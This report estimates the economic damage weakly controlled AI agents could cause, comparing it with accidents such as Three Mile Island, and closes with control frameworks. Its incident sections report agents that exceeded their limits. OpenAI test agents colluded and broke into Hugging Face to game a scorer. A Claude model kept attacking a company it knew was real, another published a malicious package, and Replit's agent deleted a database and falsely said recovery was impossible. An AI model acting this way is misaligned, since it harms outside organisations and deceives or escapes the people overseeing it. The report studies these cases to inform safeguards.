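# The Economic Damage a Weakly Controlled Autonomous AI System Could Cause, Compared with Past Technological Accidents

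## Measuring the economic damage of an accident

The economic damage of an accident is the money value of what people, firms and governments lose in it: destroyed property and data, interrupted business, lost output and, in some accounts, lives. Insurers and economists have long estimated these losses for oil spills, power cuts, reactor accidents and software failures. They now face the same task for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act on their own, which are too new to have a long record of losses. Estimates of what these systems could cost therefore rely heavily on comparison with older accidents. Such a comparison is valid only if both figures count the same kinds of loss in dollars of the same year, and published figures often do not.

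### AI agents and weak control

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans its own steps and acts through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. Typical actions include placing orders, moving funds and modifying software, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring such systems written by people from insurers, universities and AI companies. An agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft for a person to send.

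An agent is weakly controlled when the people responsible for it cannot reliably limit what it may do, see what it is doing or stop it in time. Suppose a grocer gives an agent the shop's credit card and tells it to keep the shelves full. On Friday evening, a typing error in the sales records leads the agent to order 400 crates of milk instead of 40. A spending limit on the card would block the order, and an alert to the grocer's phone would let her cancel it. Without either, she learns of the order when the lorry arrives on Monday. The agent can cause this loss without ill intent or great intelligence, as long as it can spend money and nobody checks on it over the weekend.

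Loss of control is a more serious condition, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and regaining control is difficult or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared two definitions that large groups of experts had negotiated. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* is stricter and requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. A coding agent that wipes a company's database against instructions arguably meets the European definition but not the stricter one, because its users can switch it off.

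### Four totals for one accident

The direct loss from an accident is what those it hits first lose in property, data and interrupted business, plus what they spend on repairs. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 pharmacies use one company's software to check prescriptions, take payment and order stock. An AI agent assigned to clear out old records deletes the company's live database and its backups, and engineers need three days to restore them. The restoration costs $30 million, medicines worth $20 million expire in storage, and the software company and the pharmacies lose $110 million in earnings, for a direct loss of $160 million.

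Drug wholesalers also lose sales, delivery firms send out half-empty vans, and patients miss work while they look for an open pharmacy. Losses like these to suppliers, customers and the wider economy are called the indirect loss. If they come to $120 million, the accident has cost $280 million in all.

The insured loss is the part that insurance pays. Half the pharmacies have no insurance against software failure. The other half have policies that exclude the first hours of closure and cap the payment after that, so insurers pay $40 million. The insured loss is usually the smallest of the published figures and often the most reliable, because insurers can add up claims.

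A fourth total, GDP at risk, is based on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. It is the output an economy is expected to lose over a stated period, usually five years, compared with a forecast without the event. Most of the pharmacies' customers buy their medicines a few days late, so the immediate shortfall is small. But pharmacy chains elsewhere become wary and delay installing similar software, and without its efficiency gains, output stays below the forecast for years. The shortfall reaches $500 million over five years.

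A newspaper could therefore correctly report the cost as $40 million, $160 million, $280 million or $500 million. Adding these figures together would count some losses twice, because the insurance payment covers part of the direct loss and the GDP figure includes some of the lost earnings. GDP measures production, so the destruction of a warehouse does not lower it by the warehouse's value, and rebuilding raises it. An accident that destroys a lot of property but interrupts little production may barely lower GDP.

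The costs of the attacks of 11 September 2001 were similarly spread. Trout and colleagues estimate the direct losses and lost output at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars. Property accounts for $42 billion of that, so counting property alone would capture little more than a quarter of the cost. Loss of life accounts for another $14 billion. The researchers attribute most of the total to a "fear factor" that changed how consumers behaved.

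### Share prices, deaths and secrets

When news of the pharmacy accident breaks, the software company's shares might lose $1.4 billion in value, five times the combined direct and indirect loss. This fall is a change in what investors will pay for a claim on the company's future profits, not a loss of output. Part of it reflects the repair bill and lost sales, which the direct loss already includes. Another part reflects customers who will move to a competitor, whose shares may rise. Some of it reflects alarm and may reverse within weeks. A deep and lasting fall across a whole market can reduce output later, if households spend less or banks lend less, but only the lost output should then be counted.

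To include deaths in a money total, economists use a convention called the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 100,000 people are each willing to pay $100 for a safety measure that will prevent one death among them. Together they would pay $10 million, and economists take that sum as the value. It measures what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not what any particular person's life is worth. An older method counts the earnings that the dead would have had, and often gives a lower figure. The choice of method can change a total considerably. The 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, so the $14 billion for loss of life comes to less than $5 million per death. At $10 million each, the same deaths would come to about $30 billion.

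Stix and colleagues use economic impact as a proxy for the severity of AI accidents, but concede that it may be imperfect. They suggest either scoring the harm to each affected person's health from 0 to 1 or measuring wellbeing instead, but both methods would need much more research before anyone could apply them to AI.

Damage to security often has no price. When an intruder copies a file, the owner still has it, so there is no missing property to value, and state secrets have no lawful market. The harm comes later, through what a rival does with the secrets, and the victim may never learn which setback to trace to the theft. Accountants can total the clean-up costs, such as investigators' fees, new passwords and replacement machines. Trout and colleagues describe a case that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reportedly uncovered in November 2025. Chinese state-backed actors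 had used Claude to automate espionage against dozens of targets, and the model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical operations without human intervention. The clean-up costs of such a campaign could be modest even if the stolen material were of great value to a foreign state, so money figures for security breaches are best read as minimums.

### Converting old figures

A dollar bought more in 1980 than it does now, so a loss from that year needs conversion before anyone sets it beside a recent one. The usual method multiplies the old figure by the change in a price index, which tracks the cost of a broad range of goods:

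loss in today's prices = loss at the time × (price index today ÷ price index at the time)

Stix and colleagues, for example, convert a US government threshold of $1 billion from 2011 into about $1.4 billion, a factor of 1.4.

This conversion corrects for prices but not for growth. A richer economy has more to lose and can bear a given loss more easily. Dividing the loss by the country's GDP in the year of the accident corrects for this. Suppose an accident cost $10 billion when prices were half of today's and the country produced $5 trillion a year. In today's prices, the loss is $20 billion. As a share of GDP, it was 0.2 per cent, which is equivalent to $60 billion in a $30 trillion economy. The $20 billion figure is what the lost goods would cost now, while the $60 billion figure is a loss of the same size relative to the larger economy.

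Trout and colleagues use a round figure of $30 trillion for current US GDP, so 1 per cent of a year's output is $300 billion, and a loss of $1 billion is about 0.003 per cent. They put the direct, health-related losses of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States at over $10 trillion in 2026 dollars, or about a third of a year's output.

### Thresholds for a severe event

Governments, insurers and AI companies have set thresholds above which they treat an event as severe. The lowest are in the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011 to identify the gravest threats to the country. Stix and colleagues report that earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure qualified as national-level events if they caused direct economic losses above $100 million. The threshold for a cyberattack on data was $1 billion. A cyberattack with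 the same direct loss as the pharmacy accident, $160 million, would therefore have qualified only if it had struck physical infrastructure.

American state law on AI has settled on $1 billion. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026; a law firm's briefing, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes it as the first legislation in the country on the safety of the most advanced AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI policy documents, contains the definition. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three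 forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature adopted the same two limits and three forms in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the State Senate's online statutes list as effective from 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill set the limits at 100 serious injuries or $1 billion, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Lawmakers later halved the number of people to 50 and kept the dollar amount.

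Both acts exclude a fall in share value from the $1 billion but include intangible property, so a stolen trade secret could count if someone can put a value on it. The wording does not mention lost sales or lost output, which made up most of the cost in the pharmacy example. It is also unclear about what counts as a single incident. If one faulty model costs 10,000 firms $200,000 each, the total is $2 billion, but a court might have to decide whether the firms suffered one incident or 10,000.

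OpenAI uses two very different damage thresholds. For legal compliance, its *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the state laws, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses, but omits the serious injuries that the statutes include. The company's own policy on the gravest dangers, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets a much higher threshold, defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That definition dates from a revision announced in April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI says it deliberately set this threshold high so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

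Insurers use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller losses, starting at roughly hundreds of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues follow that usage and reserve "societal-scale risk" for events that private insurers could hardly cover, such as a widespread collapse of infrastructure. Their rule of thumb for such events is a loss of more than $50 billion, though elsewhere in the same report they describe these risks as involving direct losses of hundreds of billions.

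| Threshold | Who uses it, and for what | What counts | Share of US GDP ($30 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million in 2011, about $140 million today | US Strategic National Risk Assessment: natural disasters, cyberattacks on physical infrastructure | Direct economic loss | 0.0005% |
| Hundreds of millions of dollars | Insurers: "catastrophic risk" | Losses from one event | about 0.001% |
| $1 billion | California and New York: "catastrophic risk" from AI | Property, tangible or intangible, in a single incident; or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured | 0.003% |
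| $1 billion in 2011, about $1.4 billion today | US Strategic National Risk Assessment: cyberattacks on data | Economic loss | 0.005% |
| $50 billion | Trout and colleagues: "societal-scale risk" | Losses, type not specified | 0.17% |
| Hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI: "severe harm" | Economic damage; or thousands of people dead or gravely injured | 0.7% and above |

The highest threshold is more than a thousand times the lowest, and "catastrophic" can mean a loss of $300 million to an underwriter or $1 billion to a Californian legislator. The thresholds also weigh lives against money differently. Setting the threshold at fifty people or $1 billion implies $20 million per person, while setting it at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars implies roughly $100 million. Nothing suggests that the drafters intended to set such a rate, but an AI accident that kills many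 people and destroys little property would cross each of these thresholds on its death toll long before its property damage became relevant.

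## What AI agents acting outside their limits have cost so far

The reported costs of the best-documented incidents in which AI agents exceeded their limits are far below any of these thresholds. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. Those incidents caused no reported damage, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (27 August 2026).

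An accident a year earlier caused only a temporary loss of data. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose tools write software from plain-language instructions. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that he could not restore the database, but he did, and he probably lost little more than time.

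### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which runs an online library where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software at the time. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires an agent to exploit a weakness in a given program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents worked on isolated virtual computers with no internet access and lacked many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

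OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. But agents found that they could use an internal store of software packages to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

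On 9 July an agent took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI cloud company, but found nothing useful there. The next day an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By 11 July agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator access to several groups of machines. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the intrusion reached 41 production servers and four private code repositories. Agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

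The attack did not improve the agents' scores. METR and Redwood told Forlini that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept flags they had obtained by cheating. But OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found the flag.

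Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system of unknown origin. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents only on 19 July, by which time they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day and publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July.

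Time to containment is the time from the start of a harmful process until it stops spreading. Here it was at least eight days, counting from when agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers to the day OpenAI began stopping the runs. Counting from 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet, it was 54 days. A team at OpenAI had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the extent of the problem.

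### Break-ins during other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation, with three organisations affected in total. The runs were flag-hunting exercises, like ExploitGym, in an environment run by a partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

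In the most serious case, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real web address. In four runs, the model broke into the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but carried on.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. It needed an email address to register. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number with which to open an email account, failed, and eventually found a free provider that let it sign up. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time. One belonged to a security company with no connection to the exercise, and the model used that company's credentials to get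 further into its systems.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, although the earliest incidents then known dated from April, about three months before. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

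On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake does not explain this case. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems in tests before release.

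### An extortion attack that destroyed data

In late June 2026, an AI agent carried out a ransomware attack, according to the security firm Sysdig. Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand money for the key. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items but never saved the key, which made recovery impossible, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026). It also deleted whole databases. According to an earlier report in The Next Web (2026), the agent's code contained a claim that it had first copied the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no sign of a copy.

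Sysdig inferred that the attack used an AI model partly because the code contained plain-English notes explaining each step. The agent also went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. But it did not carry out every step of the attack, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*.

This agent was working for a human attacker, so this is more a case of misuse than of lost control. It still shows how weak control can make a crime more destructive. Ransomware victims often pay expecting to get their data back, but a victim who paid here would not have recovered it.

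### The cost of cleaning up

An incident with no reported damage can still be expensive, because the direct loss includes repairs. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and had staff working around the clock. It did not say what this cost. Suppose 40 engineers spent 14 days on it at $1,000 a day each. Their time would cost $560,000, and the outside specialists might double that to about $1.1 million. Even ten times that total, about $11 million, would be far below $100 million, the lowest threshold for a severe event.

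OpenAI's own costs were probably larger. It locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some of its training and moved staff to security work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August. OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its research but gives no figure. It would have had some of these costs anyway, because it was also strengthening its safeguards for a more capable model, Astra. One public figure covers only part of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 in credits for access to OpenAI's models, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

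Business interruption is commonly the largest part of a cyber insurance claim, according to Reuters, but OpenAI and Hugging Face had little or none. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products, and Hugging Face apologised for any disruption without describing an outage.

### Small danger or near miss?

Losses may be low because the danger is small. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, although that rate applies to one kind of test and the search that produced it missed at least one incident. The models also lacked the safeguards of released products, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The agents were also trying only to get flags and information about a scorer, and some of OpenAI's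 agents read the message board and refused to take part.

These incidents may instead have been near misses, which avoided serious damage through luck or because of who the victim was. Forlini, for example, warns that a similar attack on a bank or a hospital could have had more serious consequences.

Luck played a large part in Anthropic's incidents. One victim was affected because of its name, another because it turned up in a scan of 9,000 targets, and the third because it installed a package during the hour it was available. Any of them could have been a hospital. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically after that hour. If it had stayed online for a weekend and kept reaching 15 systems an hour, the total would have been about 700. The real number would probably have been lower, because some of the early downloads came from automated scanners and the pace might have slowed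 once they had finished.

The agents went to Hugging Face for material related to their test. A bank would not have had that material and might also have been harder to break into. But the agents could have done much more damage with the access they had, because an intruder with administrator rights can delete data or tamper with files that other people download. Hugging Face checked its public models and software packages and found no tampering, perhaps only because tampering would not have helped the agents with the scorer.

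Agents can also do damage unintentionally. On 4 July, the volume of their activity knocked out OpenAI's internal package store. A similar overload in a hospital's records system could have delayed treatment.

Ten or so incidents are too few to show whether the danger is large, because most incidents could cost little even if it were. Suppose one incident in a hundred costs $1 billion and the rest cost nothing. The average cost is then $10 million, yet the chance that ten incidents in a row cost nothing is about 90 per cent (0.99^10). Even if one incident in four cost $1 billion, ten in a row would still cost nothing about 6 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, which they may not if companies give agents access to more valuable systems.

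The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly wrote that the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. The low losses are reasonable evidence that these agents were not trying to cause harm, but weak evidence of what would happen if an agent's task led it through an essential system.

The public record is also incomplete. Much of it comes from AI developers, which keep detailed, searchable logs of their tests. A retailer whose agent wipes out a week of orders has little reason to disclose it. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically.

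### Comparing incidents with use

More incidents are to be expected as more people use AI, so a rising count does not by itself mean that the technology is becoming more dangerous. Trout and colleagues therefore compared the growth of incidents with the growth of use between 2023 and 2025. Their incident index combines four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue drawn largely from news reports, that involve generative or other advanced AI;
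- OpenAI's figures for complaints received under European law, its own content-moderation actions and reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children;
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports to the same centre;
- lawsuits over generative or other advanced AI, of which they counted 173 in the three years.

The usage index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data models process, and business spending on access to models. Spending counts double to offset the weight of consumer use in the other measures.

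These series have different units, so the researchers divided each by its own 2023 value before averaging:

index in a given year = average of (each series in that year ÷ the same series in 2023)

They then divided the incident index by the usage index. They repeated the calculation, leaving out one series at a time, to check whether the result depended on a single source.

| | Value in 2025 (2023 = 1) | Range with one series left out |
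|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 3.77 | 2.54 to 5.94 |
| Usage index | 19.26 | 15.13 to 33.58 |
| Incidents relative to use | 0.196 | 0.112 to 0.309 |

The ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80 per cent. It also fell in 44 of the 45 variants that left out one or two series. The exception used only the two companies' own disclosures, and its incident index rose to 145.8, partly because much of the 2023 data was missing. In a separate comparison using only OpenAI's figures, the ratio fell by only about an eighth between 2024 and 2025, because the company's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold.

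Trout and colleagues conclude that use is growing much faster than incidents, but they do not claim to have measured an accident rate. That would require a count of accidents and a measure of exposure, as in crashes per million flights. Their incident index combines actual harms with allegations and harms that companies prevented. A company that improves its detection will ban more accounts even if its models are no more dangerous. Many of the incidents also involve people using chatbots rather than agents acting on their own.

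Dividing by the 2023 values also removes the absolute level of risk. A ratio that falls from 1 to 0.2 could mean that accidents fell from one per thousand tasks to one per five thousand, or from one per million to one per five million. One problem with the usage index is that newer models process far more text to produce a slightly better answer, which raises measured use without a matching increase in the work done.

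Nor does the incident index take account of size. The AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face attack, with its 700 agents, as a single incident, number 1604. An invented refund policy could count for just as much. The total loss depends on three things:

total loss = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × average loss per incident

If use rises about 19-fold and incidents per unit of use fall to about a fifth, the number of incidents still almost quadruples. The total loss also almost quadruples if the average loss per incident stays constant, and rises about elevenfold if the average loss triples. The two indices don't measure the average loss. Trout and colleagues suspect that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, citing the shift from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025.

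## Why small faults become large accidents, and what stops them

The average loss per incident depends largely on how far a fault spreads before someone stops it. Engineers and sociologists have studied such escalation for decades, mostly in power stations, aircraft and chemical plants, and they disagree about its cause. Some blame the structure of the technology, some blame the habits of the organisation that runs it, and some treat every accident as a failure of control. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island can be cited in support of all three views.

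### A stuck valve at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The generators carried heat away from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*, an industry account, the valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped as steam.

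The operators then made matters worse, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. A control-room indicator showed that the valve was closed. No instrument measured the water level around the core, which holds the nuclear fuel, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. Because that level was high, they assumed that water covered the core. They switched off the coolant pumps when the pumps began to vibrate, and they cut back the emergency water to keep the pressuriser from filling completely. The water level around the core dropped, and the fuel overheated.

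The reactor had taken only about a second to shut down, but radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing heat. The effects of an AI agent can similarly continue after it is switched off. For example, suppliers may already be filling its orders, or its malicious package may be on other people's machines.

Little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about one-sixth of a chest X-ray, and it reports no detectable health effects. The economic damage was much larger. Workers removed the fuel between 1985 and 1990 and finished processing the contaminated water in August 1993. Common estimates put the clean-up at about $1 billion in the money of the time, excluding the value of the lost reactor and the cost of replacing its electricity. The NRC's account gives no total for the clean-up. The owner also planned in 1990 to set aside $229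 million for decommissioning the plant, which is a separate cost.

### Complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" from this case, and *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia article, summarizes it. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. It is tightly coupled if its steps must follow a fixed order without delay, with little slack and few substitutes.

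A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, so a breach spreads quickly but engineers understand why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable property of the system, even if they are rare.

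Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. He concludes that society should abandon some systems with catastrophic potential, scale them back, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

A business can create both properties by connecting AI agents to one another. Suppose one agent sets a shop's prices, another reorders stock and a third pays suppliers. The pricing agent misplaces a decimal point and offers a $50 kettle for $5. Sales soar, the second agent orders 10,000 more, and the third pays for them at once. The kettles cost the shop $30 each, so selling them all at $5 loses $250,000, although two of the three agents worked correctly. A one-day delay before large payments would loosen the coupling and give the shopkeeper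 time to notice the mistake.

Perrow's theory does not fit the accident record well. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that he rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet commercial aircraft have very few accidents and no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. Mining and oil refining, which should be safer according to his theory, have poor safety records. Leveson and colleagues argue that he classified whole industries when he should have examined particular designs. They still accept that complexity and tight coupling make a design riskier, and designers can change both.

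### Organisations with few accidents

Other researchers asked why some hazardous organisations have so few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on US aircraft carriers. The operations are so complex that no one, on or off the ship, can know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but the researchers were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked from day to day.

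According to this research, safety comes from expertise, close attention to small failures and letting the people nearest the problem decide. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing, and at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops landing planes.

Three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before. An organisation that studied its minor faults might have trained its operators to recognise these failures. OpenAI missed a similar opportunity in 2026, when one of its teams noticed that its agents had unexpected internet access weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

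But the researchers chose organisations with good safety records and then looked for their shared habits. Leveson and colleagues object that this method cannot show that the habits caused the safety, or that they would work elsewhere. The organisations also had stable technology that their staff understood almost completely, and in peacetime a carrier can cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences. AI companies replace their models within months and compete to release them. Reliable habits can also lapse quickly. A patient-safety newsletter from APSF (2003) describes how a culture of reliability broke down within hours on the submarine *Greeneville*, where crew members did not question their commander.

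### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. On this account, which Leveson sets out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), an accident happens when nothing enforces the limits within which a system is safe. Whoever or whatever controls the system needs four things:

- a goal;
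- a way to affect the system;
- a model of how the system behaves;
- information about its current state.

The operators at Three Mile Island had a goal, to keep the core cool, and a way to achieve it, the emergency water. But they lacked correct information, because the indicator showed whether the valve had electrical power, not whether it was open. Their model of the reactor was also wrong, because they took a full pressuriser to mean that the core was covered. They cut back the water because this seemed sensible given what they believed.

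An accident can happen even when every part works. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer was programmed to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving the controls as they were. The computer received a warning of low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It held the flow at that low rate, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air. More reliable parts would not have helped, but a rule that the water valve must open before the catalyst valve would have. The Chernobyl accident happened even though, as Leveson and colleagues note, reactors of that design had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

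An AI agent is weakly controlled when at least one of the four things is missing. The grocer whose agent ordered 400 crates of milk had a goal, but over the weekend she had no information and no way to intervene. An agent's own report can also mislead, as the valve indicator did. Jason Lemkin found this when Replit's agent wrongly reported that his database could not be restored. A bank statement or a count of database rows is better evidence because the agent does not write it.

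### Agents can look for another way

All three theories are based on machines and people, and AI agents differ from both. An engineer can plan for a valve that sticks open, sticks closed or leaks. An agent that meets an obstacle can try something else, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it could not pay for a phone number.

This weakens Perrow's reassuring argument that catastrophes are rare because many conditions must coincide. After the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but the other necessary conditions were absent each time. An agent can try repeatedly instead of waiting for such a coincidence. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000. A single accidental fault will almost certainly be stopped, but an agent that makes 10,000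 varied attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9999^10,000).

The difference can also favour safety, because an agent, unlike a valve, can recognise a mistake and stop, as Anthropic's research model did. But Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, so a company cannot rely on an agent's judgement as its only safeguard.

### Why hours matter when a failure spreads

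Time to containment matters most when each affected system can affect others. Suppose a harmful program starts on one system and the number of affected systems doubles every hour:

systems affected = 2^(hours to containment ÷ hours per doubling)

If the number of affected systems doubles every hour, one becomes 64 after six hours and 4,096 after twelve. At $10,000 per system, repairs would cost $640,000 after six hours and about $41 million after twelve. Containing the fault at six hours instead of twelve would therefore cut the total by more than 98 per cent, whereas halving the repair cost per system would cut it by only 50 per cent.

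The final hour adds as many systems as all the earlier hours combined. Delay therefore does the most economic damage at the end, when managers may still be arguing about whether to shut down a profitable service.

In practice, spread slows as vulnerable systems run out and more attempts hit systems that are already affected. It also slows because organisations use different software and passwords, break-ins take time, and defenders repair weaknesses. Differences between targets may hinder an AI agent less than older malicious programs with one fixed method, because the agent can adapt its attack to each target. Many failures do not spread from system to system at all. Every download of the package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI came from the same source, so the package's reach would have grown steadily rather than doubled.

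The table shows how much these brakes matter. The hourly doubling is for illustration and does not come from an AI incident. The second row uses the logistic curve, a standard formula for growth towards a ceiling.

| Systems affected after | 6 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every hour, without limit | 64 | 4,096 | 262,144 |
| The same, with only 10,000 vulnerable systems | 64 | about 2,900 | about 9,600 |
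| Doubling every two hours | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Doubling every hour, but at most 20 new systems an hour | 52 | 172 | 292 |

A limit on speed helps within the first six hours, when a shortage of targets makes little difference. It also reduces the damage from a late response, because each extra hour adds 20 affected systems instead of thousands.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

A company can reduce the possible damage before it switches an agent on. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues propose a framework for doing so that focuses on where an agent works and what it can do there. They chose this focus because people can already decide these things, while researchers, they argue, do not yet agree on which abilities would let an AI system escape control or at what level those abilities become dangerous.

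An agent's deployment context is its task and its surroundings. Within the military, an agent that transcribes old documents poses less danger than one that helps select targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and is likely to escalate because of complexity and a shortage of time. This test draws on Perrow. Their examples include critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself. They would rule out some uses altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

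Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let an agent affect the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. Permissions are what the agent is allowed to do with them. For example, an agent may be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read posts. Applying the framework means checking whether the task requires each affordance, what else the agent could do with it, and how to restrict the agent's permissions to the minimum.

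Under this framework, the software company whose agent wiped the pharmacies' database would first recognise that deleting anything on a system that dispenses medicine is a high-stakes task. It would not connect the agent to the backups. The agent could mark records for deletion but not delete them, and an employee would check the list. The agent could still mark the wrong records, but the pharmacies would stay open.

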